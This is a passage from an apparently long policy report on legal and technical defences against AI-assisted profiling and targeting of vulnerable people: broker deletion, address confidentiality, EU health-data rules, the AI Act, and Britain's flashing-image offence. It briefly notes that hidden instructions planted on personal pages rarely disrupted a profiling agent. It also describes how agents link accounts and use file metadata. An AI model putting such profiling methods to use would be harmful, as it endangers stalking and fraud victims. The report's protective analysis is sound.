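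Few people used their deletion rights before DROP. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) found that about a quarter of registered brokers had received no deletion requests from Californians. The elderly people on Epsilon's lists could have benefited from making such a request, but someone who trusts a fake prize letter may not know that data brokers exist.

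The regulator can also act against brokers without waiting for requests. In January 2026 it announced a fine against Datamasters, which had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions without registering as a broker. A fraudster with such a list can find people who are ill without using AI.

### How much removal services remove

The best evidence on deletion comes from tests of paid services that send removal requests for customers. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven of them on people-search sites, which sell or display addresses and telephone numbers. After four months, the services had removed 35% of 332 listings. Opting out by hand removed 70%. In a 2025 study of four services, He, Snyder and colleagues found that the services removed 48% of the records they identified, and that participants recognized only 41% of the identified records as being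 about them.

Even a 70% success rate may be too low for someone hiding from a stalker, because the stalker needs only one listing to find her. If five sites list her address and each removal has an independent 70% chance of success, all five listings will disappear only about 17% of the time. Partial deletion helps more against a fraudster who buys lists in bulk, since each missing name is one fewer person he can call.

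Deleting data from brokers also leaves most of the sources that AI agents read untouched. Chen and colleagues' agent relied heavily on university and academic pages, professional networks and code-sharing sites. California's law does not treat such sites as brokers merely for publishing these pages.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers like credit reporting agencies, which can sell a person's report only for certain purposes, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A 2024 federal law prohibits brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The law might hinder those governments if they want to profile dissidents, but it wouldn't hinder an American stalker.

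### Hiding an address

Some laws protect only addresses. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after a lawyer killed a federal judge's son at the family's home. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their relatives demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and sue those that refuse. Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. Companies have challenged New Jersey's law as a restriction on free speech.

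Laws that let officials hide their home addresses respond to a real threat. After the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband were killed in 2025, investigators said that the accused man's notebooks listed several people-search sites. But hiding home addresses would not stop attacks at work, where most of the judges in Meloy and Amman's study were attacked. A surgeon with an angry former patient also usually has no similar right.

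More than 40 US states run address confidentiality programs for victims of abuse. The state gives the victim a substitute address, accepts it in its own records and forwards her mail. The program helps keep a new address out of public records, so it works best if she joins before she moves. It cannot remove an address that has already spread, and her former partner may still find her through a child's school or a friend's photograph.

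No good study shows how many attacks either kind of law has prevented. Comparing people who join with people who don't would be difficult, because those who join are usually already in the most danger.

### Changing what is on the page

People can also change what they publish about themselves, but false facts and hidden instructions planted on their own pages almost never disrupted profiling, as the previous section described. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from files, avoid linking people's profiles automatically, and use initials instead of full names in award announcements, among other measures. They did not test whether any of these would make their agent less effective.

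Of the 49 PDF files that the agent collected, 15 had metadata that identified the author and the software used. Seven of 49 pictures still had camera metadata, which sometimes included a location. Websites could remove metadata automatically when someone uploads a file. But most of the pictures had no camera metadata, and Shi and colleagues showed that a model can often use the scenery alone to tell where a picture was taken.

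Breaking links between accounts looks more promising. For the volunteer who commuted weekly between two cities, the agent began at a personal homepage, which linked to the hobby account where it found the places and times. Without that link, it might never have connected the homepage to the account. The film-matching test by Lermen and colleagues also suggests that writing less under one name helps. Using separate accounts for separate subjects would leave less in each, though reusing a distinctive username could link them again.

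The most direct evidence comes from volunteers whom Chen and colleagues helped to file erasure requests. Some got publishers to remove the original pages and later copies. The researchers do not report how many requests failed, and they did not run the agent again to see what it could still find. Web archives may also keep a page after its publisher deletes it. Three quarters of the volunteers had discovered information that someone else had published without their consent, so being careful about what they posted themselves would not have kept it private.

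### Health facts that nobody disclosed

Deletion deals with facts that are already recorded, and European law also restricts companies that infer new ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this prohibition broadly enough to include inferences. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects in the same way as health. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and are probably, but not certainly, for the customer. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company could therefore break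 the law by inferring from a woman's late-night messages that she is depressed, even if she is not.

One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Kurt Eichenwald's epilepsy would probably qualify. A woman who posts about her sleep has made the posts public, but arguably not the diagnosis that a model infers from them.

These rules make it harder for companies to learn people's vulnerabilities by profiling them. They do much less to restrict private individuals, because the GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activity. A man who profiles his former wife for his own use might fall within that exemption, though he would lose it if he made the profile public. The rules can also be hard to enforce against companies outside Europe. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that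 collects pictures of faces from the web, a total of about €90 million, and the company has disputed their authority over it.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This appears to address personalized harm targeting directly, but the ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

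The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that sells ruinous loans to people in extreme poverty. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include bereavement, so a fraud on a widow might qualify only because of her age or finances. Long-lasting depression could count as a disability, but a month of low mood probably would not. An AI agent that finds the address of a woman in hiding exploits her situation without changing her behaviour, so the ban seems not to cover this, even if she is killed as a result.

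The ban covers both selling and using such a system. However, the Act exempts individuals from its duties for users when they act in a "purely personal non-professional" capacity. Lawyers could argue that stalking is a crime and therefore not purely personal, but the Act is poorly suited to such cases. Its main penalty is a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and prosecutors can already charge stalkers under criminal law. A criminal group that uses a chatbot for fraud is acting professionally, so the exemption does not apply, but the group is already breaking laws that carry prison sentences.

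It is harder to say when the maker of a general chatbot is responsible. The ban could apply if the company's own design manipulates vulnerable users, even if the company did not intend it. The maker's responsibility is less clear when a user misuses an ordinary chatbot to manipulate somebody else, because the maker did not choose the victim or the purpose. The ban took effect in February 2025 and the fines in August 2025, but no well-known case has settled these points yet.

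### Britain's offence of sending flashing images

Section 183 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it a crime to send flashing images electronically, intending to harm someone with epilepsy. It came into force on January 31, 2024, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and carries up to five years in prison.

The sender can commit the offence in two ways. He may send the image believing that a particular person whom he knows or suspects to have epilepsy might see it, as John Rayne Rivello did with Eichenwald. Or he may send it with no particular person in mind, but where someone with epilepsy could foreseeably see it. This covers an attack like the one on the Epilepsy Foundation's followers. In both cases he must intend harm and have no reasonable excuse. A separate offence covers showing somebody flashing images on a device.

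Harm means a seizure, alarm or distress. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that the sender must intend harm but need not cause it, so prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim looked away in time. The Act also treats causing a message to be sent as sending it. Someone who told an AI agent to send the images would therefore be just as guilty, but someone whose agent sent them without their intending it would not be guilty.

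It is harder to tell how often prosecutors use the offence. Prentis (2024), writing as Attorney General in the letter *Online Safety Act Prosecutions*, had no figures to give. In *Crime*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Sackman (2025) explained where the government records prosecutions for flashing images but did not give the number. The Act's other offences are in use. Attenborough (2025), in *Hundreds charged with online ‘speech crimes’ under Online Safety Act*, reported that nearly 300 people had been charged under the Act. Mancunian Matters' *Fewer than 50 convictions for cyberflashing in a year* reported 57 prosecutions and 43 convictions in 2024 for sending people unwanted sexual images, which became an offence on the same day as sending flashing images.

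### One vulnerability or all of them

American prosecutors have no equivalent of section 183, so they have to use general laws against such an attack. The federal cyberstalking law covers electronic messages sent "with the intent to kill, injure, harass, [or] intimidate", as Digital Trends quotes it. In Rivello's case, the main difficulty was fitting his message into laws about patterns of conduct and deadly weapons. Intent was easier to prove, since he had also written "let's see if he dies", according to Fortune (2017). Under section 183, a single message would have been enough, without anyone having to decide whether light can be a weapon.

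A specific law also makes clear to the police that the harm is serious. The Epilepsy Society, a British charity that campaigned for section 183, recalls that many people questioned how much one seizure matters. Penney Lewis, the law commissioner who recommended considering a new offence, was struck that someone can lose their driving licence after a single seizure.

The disadvantage is that lawmakers must anticipate each vulnerability. Section 183 does not protect someone who gets migraines from flashing light, or a veteran whose stalker sends recordings of explosions. General laws on assault, stalking and harassment can cover both cases. They can also carry heavy sentences. James Strahler, whose charges included cyberstalking and publishing AI-generated images, was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

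Britain uses both approaches. Section 184 of the same Act makes it a crime to encourage or assist serious self-harm, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence doesn't require the victim to have a diagnosis or to act on the encouragement. Pressuring someone counts as encouragement. *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Olliers, describes the first conviction involving a child. The offender used so many false identities that investigators initially thought six men were targeting the girl. An AI agent could make that kind of deception much easier, but the offence would be the same.

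This law covers the type of psychological pressure that Minnesota's courts found hard to punish in William Melchert-Dinkel's case. An American version would still have to satisfy the constitutional protection of speech, which caused the difficulty in that case.

These offences can prevent an attack only by deterring the attacker or by imprisoning him before he attacks again. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Rivello tried to hide his identity, which suggests that he knew he might face consequences and expected to avoid them. Section 183 applies to acts abroad only if the sender normally lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or is a company from there, so it would not have covered someone living in the United States who attacked a British patient from there.

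### Stopping the image at the screen

A platform can still interrupt an attack at its last step. The image that harmed Eichenwald loaded when he opened his notifications. If his device had shown a still picture until he chose to play it, he would have had a chance to avoid the animation. Major social networks let users turn off automatic playback, and in 2023 Apple added a setting that dims flashing lights in supported videos.

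Such settings can have gaps. After the 2019 attack on the Epilepsy Foundation's followers, Twitter discovered that one type of animated image played even for users who had turned off autoplay, and it stopped people from posting that type. Image libraries can help too. According to the Epilepsy Society, the image library GIPHY acted after the charity found that searches for epilepsy-related terms returned flashing images, some of which attackers had used.

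No trial has measured how many seizures these changes prevent. But justifying them requires very little prediction of what attackers will do, because an image that does not flash on the screen cannot trigger a seizure by flashing. Most users never change their settings, which limits the protection that optional settings provide. Turning automatic playback off by default would protect people who have not yet been diagnosed, though everyone else would have to tap to start playback.

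British law requires less of platforms for flashing images than for some other attacks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, classes "epilepsy trolling" as a non-priority offence, so platforms must remove the content once they know about it. For priority offences, they must also take steps to prevent users from encountering the content. Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026) reports that encouraging self-harm has joined the priority list. A flashing image can cause harm in seconds, so removing it after a complaint is usually too late to protect the person who complained.

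### What victims can do

Organisations that support victims give much the same advice about AI-assisted abuse as about other abuse through technology. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence recommends keeping a record of what happens and using a device the abuser cannot access to seek help. It warns that suddenly cutting off an abuser's access can make him more dangerous, so a victim should plan for her safety before doing so. The Epilepsy Society's *How to Report Instances of Epilepsy Trolling Online* explains how to report flashing images.

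Records can matter a great deal, as they did in the case against Darren Zhou. Victims can use StopNCII, a free service, for sexual images, including AI-generated ones. It gives participating platforms a code for recognizing an image without sending them the image. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required US platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

This advice helps mostly after an attack has begun. Support organisations can do much less about an agent that quietly collects information, because the victim has nothing to save or report. She could at least run a similar agent on herself to see what is exposed.

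### Who carries the burden

Many of these measures put the burden on the people they are meant to protect. A woman hiding from a man may have to register with the state, opt out of dozens of websites, and ask her friends not to post pictures of her. She has to keep doing this, because a single lapse could be enough for him to find her.

| Measure | Step it obstructs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
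| Broker deletion | Learning the vulnerability, reaching the person | The person, then brokers |
| Substitute address | Reaching the person | The person and public offices |
| Separate accounts | Identifying the person | The person |
| Removing hidden file data | Identifying the person, learning the vulnerability | Websites |
| European health-data rules | Learning the vulnerability | Companies and regulators |
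| Flashing-image offence | Forming an intention | Police and prosecutors |
| No automatic playback | Causing the harm | The person, or the platform if it is the default |

Staying silent about an illness can also harm people. In 2012 the patient network PatientsLikeMe published a survey of its members with epilepsy. Before joining, 30% of them had known nobody else with the condition whom they could talk to, and 63% of those people had since found someone. The company was surveying its own users, who presumably liked the site, but a lonely person with a stigmatized illness plausibly gains something from meeting others. If safety advice drives such people off forums, they will lose that support to avoid an attack that would probably never have come.

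People who speak publicly help others too. Eichenwald's openness made him easier to attack, but it also let readers with epilepsy see someone with their condition working as a prominent journalist. A rule that vulnerable people should keep quiet would have prevented the attack, but only by silencing him, which the attacker may have wanted anyway.

Forums could reduce the risk without asking members to stop posting. They could keep posts out of search engines, require a login to read them, and let old posts expire, while letting members who want to be public remain so. An agent could still join under a false name, and a forum that is harder to find will also help fewer patients. The operator is better placed than members to make these choices, because one change can protect thousands of people, and members don't have to understand deanonymization before they ask for help with a medical problem.
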